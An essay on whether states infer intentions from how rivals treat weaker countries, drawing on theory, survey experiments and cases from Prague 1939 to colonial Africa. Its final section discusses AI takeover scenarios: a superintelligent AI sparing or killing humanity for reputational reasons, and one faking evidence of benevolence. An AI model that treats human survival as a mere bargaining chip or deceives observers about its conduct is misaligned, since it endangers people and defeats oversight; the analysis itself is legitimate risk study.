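When a strong state takes its neighbour's fishing grounds, an observer has to work out why. The strong state may want fish or control of the sea, or it may take whatever it can from anyone. Yoder considers this kind of ambiguity a serious obstacle to reassurance that earlier models overlooked because they treated a state's goals as equally compatible or incompatible on every issue.

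He illustrates this with China's pursuit of control over the South China Sea, where its rivals are mostly much smaller countries. He lists four possible motives: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. The United States has little reason to worry if China wants the islands for their own sake, because they matter little to Washington, but it has strong reason to worry if China wants to push back the American navy or control trade routes. China's behaviour toward its weaker rivals is consistent with either kind of motive.

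Yoder compares the observer's problem to an equation with two unknowns: whether the other state's goals conflict with the observer's on the issues the observer cares about most, and how much the other state cares about those issues. Suppose a rising state respects a trade agreement that matters greatly to a strong observer. The rising state may like the agreement, or it may dislike it but be using its limited strength on an issue it cares about more.

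A hostile state will try to exploit this uncertainty. It can explain its bad behaviour as a local matter, as Nazi Germany did when it claimed to want only to reunite ethnic Germans. It can also present its good behaviour as evidence of how it will act on the issues that matter most to the observer. A state that has treated one small neighbour generously will want others to think it is generous in general, even if it only wanted that neighbour's vote at the United Nations.

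States that make threats have less reason to mislead others about which issue matters to them. A government that wants a concession on one issue does better to say so, and admitting that it cares less about another can make the claim more believable. In the 1960s, for example, the United States accepted that it would give way over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible. This may be one reason a strong state can learn about another's resolve more easily than about its goodwill.

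A rising state's early conduct can also mislead distant powers. Rising powers tend to deal with disputes in their own region first, and these often matter far more to them than to distant powers. Harshness toward neighbours could therefore stop once the state has what it wants locally, as Yoder thinks happened with the United States in the nineteenth century. Restraint toward a distant power can be just as misleading, since a rising state may not yet be strong enough to challenge that power's interests.

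Looking at how a strong state treats several weak countries can help explain its behaviour. If it bullies one neighbour over fish, it may just want the fish. If it also cheats another over debts and mistreats a third's migrants, the local explanations become less plausible and a general willingness to exploit the weak becomes more plausible. But even this would establish only how the state treats countries that can't hit back. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders learned little about American resolve in Europe from conflicts in the Third World, which suggests that observers may also learn little about how a state will treat strong countries from how it treats weak ones.

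### Whether great powers can ever be confident

Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can learn enough about each other's intentions from their conduct, including how they treat weaker states. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he defines intentions as a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know these plans, even in a democracy, and they have good reasons to lie. Aggressive states try to look peaceful to catch others off guard, and peaceful states may try to look aggressive to deter attackers.

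Rosato directly challenges Kydd's argument by saying that a state's goals reveal little about its intentions, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. If he is right, a government that proves it isn't greedy by treating minorities and small neighbours kindly could still endanger a strong observer. This is a good objection, although an observer that knows its rival is acting from fear can at least try to reassure it.

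Rosato also accepts that others can learn something from a state's past actions if it still has the same leader with the same goals, and its domestic politics and international environment have not changed. He thinks these conditions almost never hold. Conduct toward the weak fails his test because a strong opponent is a different environment. Even knowing a state's present plans perfectly would not reveal its future ones, because its leaders may be replaced or change their minds. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), calls this view "intentions pessimism" and applies it even to supposed cases of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906.

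Glaser, Kydd and colleagues responded to Rosato in *Correspondence* (*International Security*, 2015). The four critics come from different schools. Charles Glaser and Kydd have argued that a state can reveal its motives through actions that an aggressor would be unwilling to take, such as giving up offensive weapons. Mark Haas and John Owen have put more weight on ideology. Haas has argued that leaders feel more threatened by governments whose beliefs are far from their own, and Owen that liberal states tend to trust one another. Rosato answers such claims by saying that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. But Owen's theory depends on whether liberals *see* another state as liberal, so the example weakens it less than it seems to if the Allies didn't see Germany that way.

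Rosato argues that great powers can rarely be confident that others are benign, and this is hard to dispute. But governments often have to act without that confidence. A state that lowers its estimate of the risk of attack from 30 percent to 10 percent may still keep a large army but decide not to start an arms race. Conduct toward the weak matters if it produces even small changes like this. Yoder takes a middle position, arguing that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve but possible under some conditions.

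*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2021) reports a laboratory test of Kydd's model of how mutually benign actors can build trust. The results strongly supported the model's predictions about the direction of signals' effects. This counts against the claim that such signals convey nothing, but participants in a laboratory game know the rules and the possible types of opponent, which Rosato says governments don't know.

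### Observers that expect to become weak

How a state treats the weak matters much more to an observer that may become weak itself. The size of this difference depends on how likely the observer is to become weak.

Suppose a declining state can hold back a rising one for good by giving up 10 units of payoff now. If it does nothing and later becomes weak, bad treatment will lower its payoff by 40. As in the earlier example, it puts the probability of bad treatment of the weak at 0.4 before seeing anything, 0.25 after seeing kindness to a weak neighbour, and 0.625 after seeing harshness.

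| Chance that the observer becomes weak (invented numbers) | Expected loss before any evidence | Expected loss after kindness | Expected loss after harshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 12.8 | 8 | 20 |

The observer should act to hold the rising state back whenever the expected loss from leaving it alone is more than 10. If the observer has a 0.1 chance of becoming weak, it should leave the rising state alone however that state treats the neighbour. At 0.5, it should act if the rising state treats the neighbour harshly. At 0.8, it should act unless the rising state treats the neighbour kindly. A rising state that everyone expects to dominate therefore has the most to gain from treating small countries well.

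This fits Yoder's account of when states reassure each other. The observer must be unsure of the other state's goals and able to protect itself in a way that hurts that state, whose goals must not be so hostile that it would rather grab what it wants immediately. The second condition implies that a concern to look benign restrains a rising state only while somebody can still punish it for looking hostile. Once it has overtaken every observer, it can treat all weaker states as it likes, including the former great powers.

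How a government treats weak states is more relevant to a strong state that expects to become weak, but that evidence will usually be older by the time the state needs it. A state that fears decline in twenty-five years has to guess how a government that doesn't yet exist will behave. Rosato's point that leaders and plans change is strongest in this case. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's evidence that a record of retreat outlasts the leader responsible is some help, but it concerns resolve and covers at most a decade.

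A former great power may also differ from the small countries it has been watching. It may keep nuclear weapons, which would protect it from much of what happened to them, or the new dominant state may hold old grudges against it. Small countries that were once rivals of the dominant state are probably a better guide than those that were always its clients.

A strong state may react to another state's mistreatment of a weak one without inferring anything about that state's character. A rising power that conquers a small neighbour gains land, ports and people, which gives other states reason to arm themselves whatever they think of its motives. To show from real cases that reputations transfer, researchers have to rule out that other states were reacting only to this gain in power.

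### Aid to poor countries and American fears

Powers and Strange asked Americans to judge a rising power by its conduct in a much poorer country. In the summer of 2021, they surveyed 813 people who worked at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups. Earlier that year, they had surveyed 551 members of the public from a volunteer panel. Both groups read about an unnamed, undemocratic country that had a fast-growing economy and was on course to be much more powerful in twenty-five years.

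The researchers randomly varied the country's aid and investment programme. In one version the programme helped people in need, hired local workers, published its spending and cooperated with other aid agencies. In the other it mostly helped rich and well-connected people, rarely hired locals, revealed little and didn't coordinate with anyone. Respondents read that the country had invested in either Haiti or the Dominican Republic. Separately, they varied whether the country's leaders said they were satisfied with how powerful states ran the main international economic institutions.

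These are the results for the aid programme from the 2023 version of the study, rounded to whole numbers:

| Share who agreed that the country... | Experts, good programme | Experts, bad programme | Public, good programme | Public, bad programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is a threat to American national security | 30% | 56% | 26% | 43% |
| will try to change international rules in ways that hurt the United States | 43% | 71% | 37% | 56% |
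| should have more influence in major economic institutions | 63% | 39% | 41% | 25% |

The effects are large, especially among the experts. The description didn't say that the country had harmed the United States, but respondents who read about the bad programme were far more likely to see the country as a threat to American security. They therefore generalised from poor countries to a superpower, and from development aid to national security. The change in issue is notable because evidence from alliances, debts and disputes suggests that reputations don't easily carry over between issues.

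The country's statements had smaller effects, which depended on its behaviour. Among experts who read about the bad programme, almost the same share saw a threat whether or not the leaders sounded satisfied. Among those who read about the good programme, sounding satisfied lowered the share by 15 percentage points. The public reacted in much the same way. The statements did not make either group noticeably more willing to give the country influence. The abstract of the published version (2025) describes the same overall pattern.

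Powers and Strange also considered whether respondents feared the bad programme because they thought it would buy more political influence. But large majorities expected the country to gain influence over the recipient's foreign policy in every version. The experts thought the good programme would make the country more popular with the recipient's public, by about 12 points, yet they feared the country less in that version. This suggests that they were judging its intentions.

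It is harder to tell which part of the country's conduct respondents were judging. The bad programme neglected poor people, but it also ignored the practices of the World Bank and other institutions where the United States has a lot of influence. Respondents may have cared little about Haitians and concluded only that a country that ignores these practices would break other rules too. The study would have given clearer evidence about treatment of the weak if one version had described a programme that ignored these practices but helped poor people.

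All respondents also read that the country would become much more powerful. The scenario therefore suits an observer that fears future weakness, but the experiment can't show whether that fear made the aid programme matter. Even after reading about the good programme, 43 percent of experts still expected the country to try to change the rules at America's expense. That fits both Rosato's claim that confidence is hard to gain and his critics' view that observers learn something from behaviour.

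### China's record with Vietnam

The second experiment is closer to a dispute between strong states. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, start from the premise that a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will end the matter. A powerful state has no trouble making its threats believable, but its power makes its assurances less believable because it could easily come back with more demands. They argue that it can compensate with a reputation for restraint, earned by keeping the agreements it has forced on others and not asking for more.

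In March 2018, 1,028 Americans read a scenario set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if it refused. Half read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and half that China did.

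Respondents also read about a fictional 2020 agreement in which China and Vietnam divided the Paracel Islands. In one version, China had kept to the deal for five years, while in the other it had recently pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Respondents then said how likely China was to challenge the American military presence if the United States refused the demand, and even if it gave in.

| What changed in the scenario | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist the demand (four-point scale) |
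|---|---|---|---|
| China had military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China had kept its agreement with Vietnam | no detectable effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As Cebul and colleagues expected, Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. China's record with Vietnam affected belief in the assurance more than the balance of power did, but barely affected belief in the threat. Cebul and colleagues estimate that respondents were about 13 percent less willing to resist China when it had kept its agreement.

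This is the most direct experimental evidence that a strong observer uses a state's conduct toward a weak country to judge whether it can trust that state. Vietnam is far weaker than China, and the question was about what China would do to the United States. The transfer was fairly easy in other respects, because both disputes were about islands that China claimed in nearby seas and both involved an agreement under pressure. The effect was modest, at about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and China's record with Vietnam explained only about 2 percent of the variation in how much people trusted China's assurance.

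As with the Arcadia experiment, the design can't separate the effects of good and bad conduct, so restraint may have raised trust in China or bullying may have lowered it.

The same data allow a rough test of the argument from expected weakness. If respondents used Vietnam's experience as a preview of how China would treat a weaker United States, the record should have mattered more when China had military superiority. With controls for respondents' backgrounds, the record raised belief in the assurance by 0.29 points when the United States was superior and by 0.42 when China was. The difference is in the predicted direction, but its standard error is 0.16, so it could easily be due to chance.

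In this experiment, a reputation for restraint helped China get islands that Japan administered. Respondents were readier to give in because they thought China would stop there. A state could therefore treat one weak country fairly in order to take something from a third party with less resistance. Respondents could not tell from the scenario whether China's restraint toward Vietnam came from goodwill or from calculation.

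Neither experiment varied the strength of the country affected. A researcher could do this by telling some respondents that a rising power had broken an agreement with Vietnam, and others that it had broken the same agreement with Russia. If observers think that states treat the weak differently, a broken agreement with Vietnam should worry them much less than one with Russia. If they follow Kydd's logic, keeping the agreement with Vietnam should reassure them more than keeping it with Russia, because Russia could have enforced it.

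## Historical cases of strong states watching how another treats the weak

Unlike the respondents in the Vietnam experiment, governments decide for themselves what to pay attention to. Germany's occupation of Prague in 1939 and Soviet conduct in Poland from 1944 alarmed other great powers, and Soviet restraint in Eastern Europe in 1989 reassured them. But before 1914, European governments committed atrocities in their colonies and mostly continued to trust one another to keep treaties.

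Four cases can't establish how often governments judge a state by how it treats weaker ones. The first three are famous partly because the observers changed their minds so much, and a random sample would include many small countries whose fate no great power thought about for long. But there are good records of how officials interpreted the conduct in these cases.

### Prague, March 1939

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that this was his last territorial claim in Europe and that he wanted no Czechs in the Reich. On 15 March 1939 German troops entered Prague, and Hitler made the Czech lands a German "protectorate". Sixteen days later Chamberlain promised to defend Poland. Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London,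 had just written in his diary that he couldn't believe Chamberlain would make such a commitment in Eastern Europe, according to *What's the context?* (2019), an article by Foreign Office historians.

Within hours, British ministers saw the German occupation as something new. The Cabinet's secret minutes from that morning, *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1939), record the war secretary, Leslie Hore-Belisha, saying that Hitler had until then brought only Germans into the Reich, and that ruling other peoples began a second phase. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, also thought it significant that Germany had used its shock tactics to dominate non-Germans for the first time.

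They did little about it that day. They postponed two ministers' visits to Berlin, left the ambassador in place, and agreed that Britain's guarantee of Czechoslovakia's frontiers had lapsed because the country had broken up. Chamberlain suggested that Hitler was making up for the military triumph he had missed in the autumn.

Chamberlain spoke differently in Birmingham on 17 March, in a speech the British government later printed in *Documents Concerning German-Polish Relations and the Outbreak of Hostilities*. He asked how anyone could rely on "any other assurances that come from the same source", and whether Germany was moving toward an attempt to dominate the world by force. He still refused to make "new unspecified commitments", and his biographer Robert Self finds only a hint of a new policy at the end of the speech.

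Three days later Halifax explained to the House of Lords why British policy might have to change. He argued that a country can stay out of other people's quarrels as long as a direct attack on it seems unlikely, but that once an ambitious power may attack one country after another, self-defence becomes a reason to accept wider obligations. Germany's treatment of the Czechs had raised Halifax's estimate of the danger to Britain, which makes this a clear example of transfer from weak to strong.

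British ministers learned more from Hitler's occupation of Prague than from his earlier moves because it helped them distinguish between two theories of what he wanted. Until then, according to the historian Richard J. Evans in *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, he had seemed to the British to be only recovering what the Treaty of Versailles had unjustly denied Germany. A government that wanted only to unite Germans and a government that wanted to dominate Europe would both have taken Austria and the Sudetenland, but only the second had much reason to take Prague. Even after the occupation, Chamberlain said the earlier changes had had some justification. The Nazis' persecution of Jews had shocked the British public but had not led the government to offer guarantees in Eastern Europe.

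There are other explanations for the change in policy. Offstein (1966), in *The British Guarantee to Poland, March 31, 1939*, argues that an angry public drove British diplomacy in these weeks. Public anger may explain why ministers acted, but they had privately called the occupation a new phase on the first morning, before the public had had much time to react. The Foreign Office historians put more weight on France, which was willing to fight for Poland as it had not been for Czechoslovakia. The Chiefs of Staff also advised that if Britain had to fight Germany, it should do so alongside France and Poland. London was full of rumours about where Hitler would strike next, from Holland to Romania. These factors help explain why Britain chose Poland and acted so hastily, but not why ministers had stopped believing that Hitler would be satisfied.

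Germany also gained Czech weapons and bank reserves, which made it more dangerous whatever Hitler intended. Yarhi-Milo's chapter *British Decision Makers' Perceptions of Nazi Germany's Intentions*, based on British archives, finds only weak support for the idea that leaders inferred his intentions from German military strength, and better support for the idea that they inferred them from Germany's actions.

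Chamberlain was learning from how Germany had treated Britain as well as from how it had treated its weak neighbour, Czechoslovakia, and the two lessons are hard to separate. Hitler had broken assurances he gave to Chamberlain personally, and Chamberlain complained in Birmingham that Hitler had also ignored their agreement to consult each other.

### Poland, 1944–46

In August 1944 the Polish Home Army, the resistance loyal to the government in exile in London, rose against the Germans in Warsaw as Soviet forces approached. For weeks Stalin refused to let American planes land on Soviet airfields after dropping supplies to the city, and the Germans crushed the rising. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Stalin promised Roosevelt and Churchill that he would broaden the communist-led government he had set up in Poland and that the country would hold free elections. The following month,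 Soviet security forces invited sixteen leaders of the Polish underground to talks and arrested them. Poland's communists falsified a referendum in 1946 and a general election in January 1947.

The American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, had asked for the landing rights himself and blamed the refusal on ruthless political calculation. In September 1944 he warned Washington that the Soviet Union would become a "world bully" unless the United States objected, and that this would affect China and the Pacific too. He was generalising across regions and opponents, although part of his complaint was that Moscow kept ignoring American requests.

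American officials disagreed about what Soviet conduct in Poland showed. On 23 April 1945, President Harry Truman, eleven days into office, asked his advisers how hard to press the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, over Poland. The diplomat Charles Bohlen took minutes. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, said that Poland was not an isolated incident and that Moscow wanted to dominate its neighbours. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, said that the Soviets had kept their word on the big military matters and had often done better than they promised. Admiral William Leahy, who had been at Yalta, had never expected Stalin to allow a free government in Poland and thought the Yalta agreement could be read in two ways.

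Forrestal treated the Soviet Union as having one general reputation, while Stimson treated it as having several partial ones. Truman followed the advice to be firm and spoke sharply to Molotov that evening.

Stimson had some evidence on his side. In October 1944 Stalin had agreed that Britain would have the main say in Greece, and Churchill later wrote that Stalin kept this bargain faithfully while British troops fought Greek communists in Athens. An observer who judged Stalin only by Poland would have expected him to interfere. Stalin himself asked Truman to discount his treatment of Poland. He said that nobody had consulted him about whether the governments of Greece and Belgium were representative, and that he expected the same freedom in Poland.

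Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins told Stalin in May 1945 that Poland mattered less for its own sake than as a symbol of whether the United States and the Soviet Union could work together. Even so, in July the United States recognised a Polish government that was only slightly broader than the previous one.

By 1946 the Americans had other reasons for suspicion. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the date Moscow had agreed to withdraw them, and Stalin was demanding bases at the Turkish straits. George Kennan's "Long Telegram" from Moscow that February, which was highly influential in Washington, attributed Soviet policy mainly to Russian insecurity and communist ideology. Red Army troops in the middle of Germany would have worried American planners even if Stalin had treated the Poles well. Truman also had Polish-American voters to think about.

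Truman complained about Soviet conduct over Poland and Iran in a January 1946 letter to his secretary of state, which he may never have sent, and predicted an invasion of Turkey. He was inferring how the Soviets would treat one weak country from how they had treated others, and an invasion of Turkey would threaten American interests. Poland probably did make American officials quicker to expect the worst. But Stalin had made his promise about Polish elections to Roosevelt, so this case is ambiguous in the same way as Prague.

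### Eastern Europe, 1989

Soviet troops put down a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and ended reforms in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989, when communist governments fell across the region, several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks. US President George H. W. Bush began that year warily, and his national security adviser said in January that the Cold War was not over. But when Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev off Malta in December, he offered economic cooperation.

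This looks like a good example of Kydd's logic, since small countries could not have forced Gorbachev to let them go. But some of the most important American observers had changed their minds before 1989. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses archives and interviews to trace how Ronald Reagan, his secretary of state George Shultz and defence secretary Caspar Weinberger judged Soviet intentions during Reagan's second term. Reagan considered Soviet intentions expansionist until the middle of 1987. Over the next year, he and Shultz came to believe those intentions had changed.

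Two events in 1988 mattered especially to both men, and each concerned people who were much weaker than the Soviet state. One was the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Shultz thought this broke with the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow claimed a right to keep communist governments in power by force. The other was Gorbachev's proposal to give Soviet citizens competitive elections, independent courts and freedom of speech. (The Soviet army had also been failing in Afghanistan for years, so a government with unchanged aims might have left too.)

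Reagan and Shultz also drew on their direct dealings with Moscow. Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and after four summits Reagan described their relationship as close to a friendship. Reagan had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and he was greatly impressed when some of them began to receive exit permits.

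Weinberger watched the same events and drew no such conclusion. In 1990 he wrote that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. American intelligence agencies concentrated on Soviet weapons, and their estimates from 1985 to 1987 treated Gorbachev's cooperation as a way to protect Soviet power in the long run. Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders notice evidence that fits their existing beliefs or that they have experienced vividly, while intelligence agencies rely on what they are organised to count. If so, good treatment of the weak will reassure only some officials in a government.

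Wohlforth (2000), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, finds Soviet restraint in 1989 unsurprising because force had become too expensive. The Soviet economy was declining, and East Germany was nearly bankrupt by November. A crackdown would have cut off Western credit and left Moscow paying to hold down its allies. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, add that Gorbachev would have been happy to keep Eastern Europe if its citizens had not organised against their governments, but Soviet leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice as much to keep it. They argue that decline made retrenchment likely, not inevitable. They are responding to Robert English, who gives more weight to the reformers' convictions.

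If Wohlforth is right, the events of 1989 were weaker evidence of goodwill than they seemed, because a hostile government that had run out of money might have done the same. This doesn't show what Western leaders believed at the time. Reagan and Shultz rarely judged Soviet intentions by the size of the Soviet arsenal, but Wohlforth is writing about economic power more broadly, and he cites documents and memoirs in which American officials saw it shifting in their favour. Western governments could also relax without crediting Gorbachev's character, because an attack on Western Europe became much harder as Moscow lost control of Poland and East Germany.

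Their reassessment also held after Soviet troops killed about twenty people at a demonstration in Tbilisi in April 1989 and fourteen civilians in Vilnius in January 1991. Western governments protested, especially over Vilnius, but in July 1991 the United States signed a major nuclear arms treaty with Gorbachev. The Georgians and Lithuanians lived inside Soviet borders, and their treatment mattered less to Western security than that of the Poles and East Germans.

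### Colonial violence and the standard of civilisation

When Halifax condemned the occupation of Prague, he also rejected German apologists' comparison of it to the history of the British Empire. He said Britain had left "a trail of freedom" wherever it had been. Many of the empire's subjects would have disagreed, but the great powers had long treated their conduct in their colonies as separate from what they expected of one another.

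In September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener killed more than 10,000 Sudanese in a few hours at Omdurman and lost about fifty men. Later that month, Kitchener met a small French expedition that had raised its flag at Fashoda, further up the Nile. The two commanders had a drink together and left the dispute to their governments. France gave way under the threat of war, the two countries agreed on a boundary in 1899, and in 1904 they settled most of their other colonial disputes in the Entente Cordiale. Britain's conduct at Omdurman did not stop France from relying on British commitments.

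Germany's conduct in South West Africa, now Namibia, is an even harsher example. Between 1904 and 1908, most of the Herero people and about half of the Nama died as German forces shot them, drove them into the desert and held them in camps. Britain ruled the neighbouring territory and knew a good deal about this. It still negotiated with Germany over the Baghdad railway and the future of Portugal's colonies, and had reached provisional agreements on both by the summer of 1914. Britain published a detailed official report on the atrocities in 1918, when it wanted to stop Germany from getting the colony back.

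In *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002), Keene argues that Europeans of this period lived with two international orders. Inside Europe the purpose was toleration, so states recognised one another as equals and kept out of one another's internal affairs. Outside Europe it was "civilisation", which was supposed to mean trade, good government and secure property. In Keene's example, a British diplomat would have found it inconceivable to claim any sovereign power over the French, while a colleague in the colonial service would have thought it quite proper to take over an Indian prince's powers, even if earlier treaties guaranteed them.

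The second order rested on the idea that several authorities could share sovereignty over one territory. In the chapter *Two patterns of order in modern world politics*, Keene connects this idea to the seventeenth-century Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius, who also held that individuals had property rights under the law of nations. Unlike Grotius, later Europeans reserved divided sovereignty for non-Europeans, and by the middle of the nineteenth century their lawyers widely accepted a division between a family of civilised nations and a backward world beyond it.

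Historians call the test for joining that family the "standard of civilisation". Roughly, a government had to protect foreigners and their property, run courts and an administration that Europeans considered adequate, maintain diplomatic relations and accept European international law. The Scottish lawyer James Lorimer, whose 1883 treatise Keene treats as exemplary, divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples and reserved full political recognition for the civilised. An observer who thought this way would not have taken a state's broken treaty with an African ruler as evidence that it would break one with France, because the same rules had never covered both.

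A simpler explanation is that Britain was careful with France because it feared the French navy, and had no such reason to be careful with the Sudanese, regardless of what its lawyers wrote. Governments may also have learned little about each other from colonial violence because so many of them practised it, just as they learn less from a broken alliance when many states are breaking theirs. A government that criticised a rival's conduct in its colonies would have invited questions about its own.

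These explanations are hard to separate because colonised peoples were both weak and outside the rules. Japan's case helps a little. Britain agreed to give up its separate courts there in July 1894, after Japan had rebuilt its legal system on European lines but shortly before its victory over China showed how strong it had become. This timing suggests that the standard had some influence of its own, although the British could already see Japan's navy growing.

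The boundary between the two orders did not last. According to Keene, Europeans began to apply the language of civilisation to one another in the First World War, and this change peaked in the struggle against Nazism. Chamberlain and Halifax were reacting to a government that treated a European people much as Europeans had treated peoples outside Europe.

### The Congo Free State

Britain did object to the colonial regime in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his personal possession from 1885. His officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect rubber by taking hostages, burning villages and killing or mutilating people, and the population fell drastically. The House of Commons called for action in 1903, and the British consul Roger Casement reported on the abuses the next year. Edmund Morel, a former shipping clerk, built a mass campaign against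 them. Belgium took the colony from its king in 1908, and Britain refused to recognise the transfer until 1913.

The Congolese were as far outside the "family of civilised nations" as the Herero, but Leopold had obligations to the other powers. The General Act of the Berlin Conference of 1885 required him to allow free trade in the Congo and look after its inhabitants. Campaigners complained that he had broken both promises, and British merchants shut out by his monopolies had their own reasons to support the campaign. Leopold was also easy to confront because Belgium was a small country. Britain said much less about concession companies that used similar methods in the neighbouring French Congo, at a time when it wanted French friendship.

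The British government concluded only that Leopold was unfit to rule Africans, and it wanted a better colonial government in his place. It did not conclude that Belgium's promises in Europe were worthless or that its own promises to Belgium no longer counted. In August 1914 Britain went to war when Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality both countries had guaranteed in 1839.

### Security, promises and shared rules

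| Case | Effect on the observer's own security | Promise to the observer | Victims' standing in the observer's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, 1939 | Germany came closer to dominating Europe | Broken (Munich) | A recognised European state |
| Poland, 1944–46 | Soviet power reached central Europe | Broken (Yalta) | A recognised European state |
| Eastern Europe, 1989 | The Soviet threat to Western Europe shrank | No recent promise central to the case | Recognised European states |
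| Colonial wars before 1914 | Usually small | Usually none | Outside the family of civilised nations |
| Congo Free State | Small | Broken (Berlin Act) | Outside it, but under the powers' declared protection |

In the three European cases, the weak country's fate directly affected the observer's security, and in two of them the strong state had also broken a promise to the observer. In most colonial wars neither was true, and the observers did not think the victims had the same rights as Europeans. The Congo case suggests that a broken promise can be enough to make a strong state protest, though not enough to change how it expects the promise-breaker to behave in Europe.

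We can't tell from the cases which of these differences mattered most, because they nearly always occurred together. The colonial cases are also decades older than the others, and ideas about race and empire changed a great deal in between. In the first three cases, the observers whose reasoning we can follow were British or American, so those cases provide little evidence of what a dictatorship would conclude from the same conduct.

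A better test would be a case in which a strong state mistreated a recognised but distant country, having made no promises to the observer about that country. The American conflicts in the Third World that Hopf studied may be the closest match, although he was looking for lessons about resolve.

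## Whether rival AIs would judge an AI by its treatment of humans

Some writers on AI risk hope that reputation would protect humans from AI systems too powerful for humans to punish or resist. They argue that an AI strong enough to destroy humanity might spare it to show other AIs of similar strength that it can be trusted. Nobody has yet observed AIs that powerful dealing with one another, so findings about governments are only indirect evidence on this argument. Experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots, add some direct evidence about weaker AIs.

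### The case for sparing humans

In the preface to a 2007 book, J. Storrs Hall urged future AIs to keep the rough consciences people had given them, because a conscience would help them cooperate with other AIs. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) makes the argument at much greater length. Its intended reader is an AI that doesn't care about people, such as the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

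Turchin argues that an AI that had spread across the galaxy could look after humanity with a millionth of its resources, which would still be the energy of about 100,000 stars. If looking after people improved the AI's chance of survival by more than one in a million, even a paperclip maximizer could expect to make more paperclips by doing so.

The improvement is supposed to come from later encounters, which Turchin explains with a decision theory puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town. In town he will have no reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this leaves him where he is. Turchin compares humanity to the driver, since people create an AI and hope that it will treat them well in return when they can no longer make it do so. The hitchhiker has a reason to pay if he will need more lifts from drivers who know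 whether he paid last time. For an AI, these later drivers could be alien civilisations, the AIs it builds, or whoever runs the simulation if its world is simulated.

Chakrabarti (2025) makes a similar appeal in a letter to future AIs, which updates a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. Chakrabarti argues that AIs may want to trade with one another, and that trade is easier when everyone respects property. An AI that preserved humans and their ecosystem would give future trading partners some evidence that it wouldn't rob them. Chakrabarti adds that an AI friendly to humans might already be in hiding, and might fight an AI that harmed people. That threat would work even if reputations never transferred, because the friendly AI would be defending something it valued.

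As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an indifferent AI sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a powerful observer that knows its record. A good record makes the observer one percentage point more likely to cooperate, and cooperation is worth a tenth of everything the AI has. The expected gain is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or a millionth of the AI's resources. Benevolence would then break even, because Turchin thinks it would use the same share. If the record made no difference to the observer, the gain would be zero, however likely the meeting was.

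Turchin intends the message as a last resort for when every other safety measure has failed, and guesses that publishing it raised humanity's chances of survival by about 1 percent. Turchin also accepts that an AI that is kind only for practical reasons might stop being kind as soon as its peers could no longer check on it.

### Why rivals might not care

Critics reply that sparing the helpless and keeping bargains with equals may be unrelated. A paperclip maximizer would keep a bargain with another AI as long as it produced paperclips. A rival that understood this would also expect the maximizer to kill humans, so it would learn nothing new when that happened. In terms of the earlier formal models, the critics think there is very little chance that one trait governs both kinds of conduct.

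This is a strong objection if rivals already know what an AI wants. If they don't, its treatment of humans could help them find out. But an AI would give up little by sparing humans, which makes sparing them attractive but also weak evidence that the AI is benign. Suppose benign AIs would spare humans 99 percent of the time and ruthless ones 95 percent. An observer who thinks an AI is 50 percent likely to be benign should raise that to only 51 percent after seeing it spare humans, but lower it to 17 percent after seeing it kill them. Humans could therefore benefit from the argument even if sparing them proved almost nothing, as long as killing them would show that an AI was probably ruthless.

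An AI might also fake the evidence. It could kill its creators and invent a happier history, or keep them in misery and broadcast pictures of contented people. Defenders of the argument answer that radio signals from Earth are already travelling at the speed of light, so an AI couldn't hide that humans had existed. But a distant observer couldn't learn from those signals how the AI treated people afterwards, though rival AIs on Earth would be much harder to fool.

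Rival AIs may also have better evidence of an AI's trustworthiness than its record with humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, have argued that AIs may not need to guess whether another AI will steal from them, because they could inspect its mind, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or build a third AI together to represent both sides.

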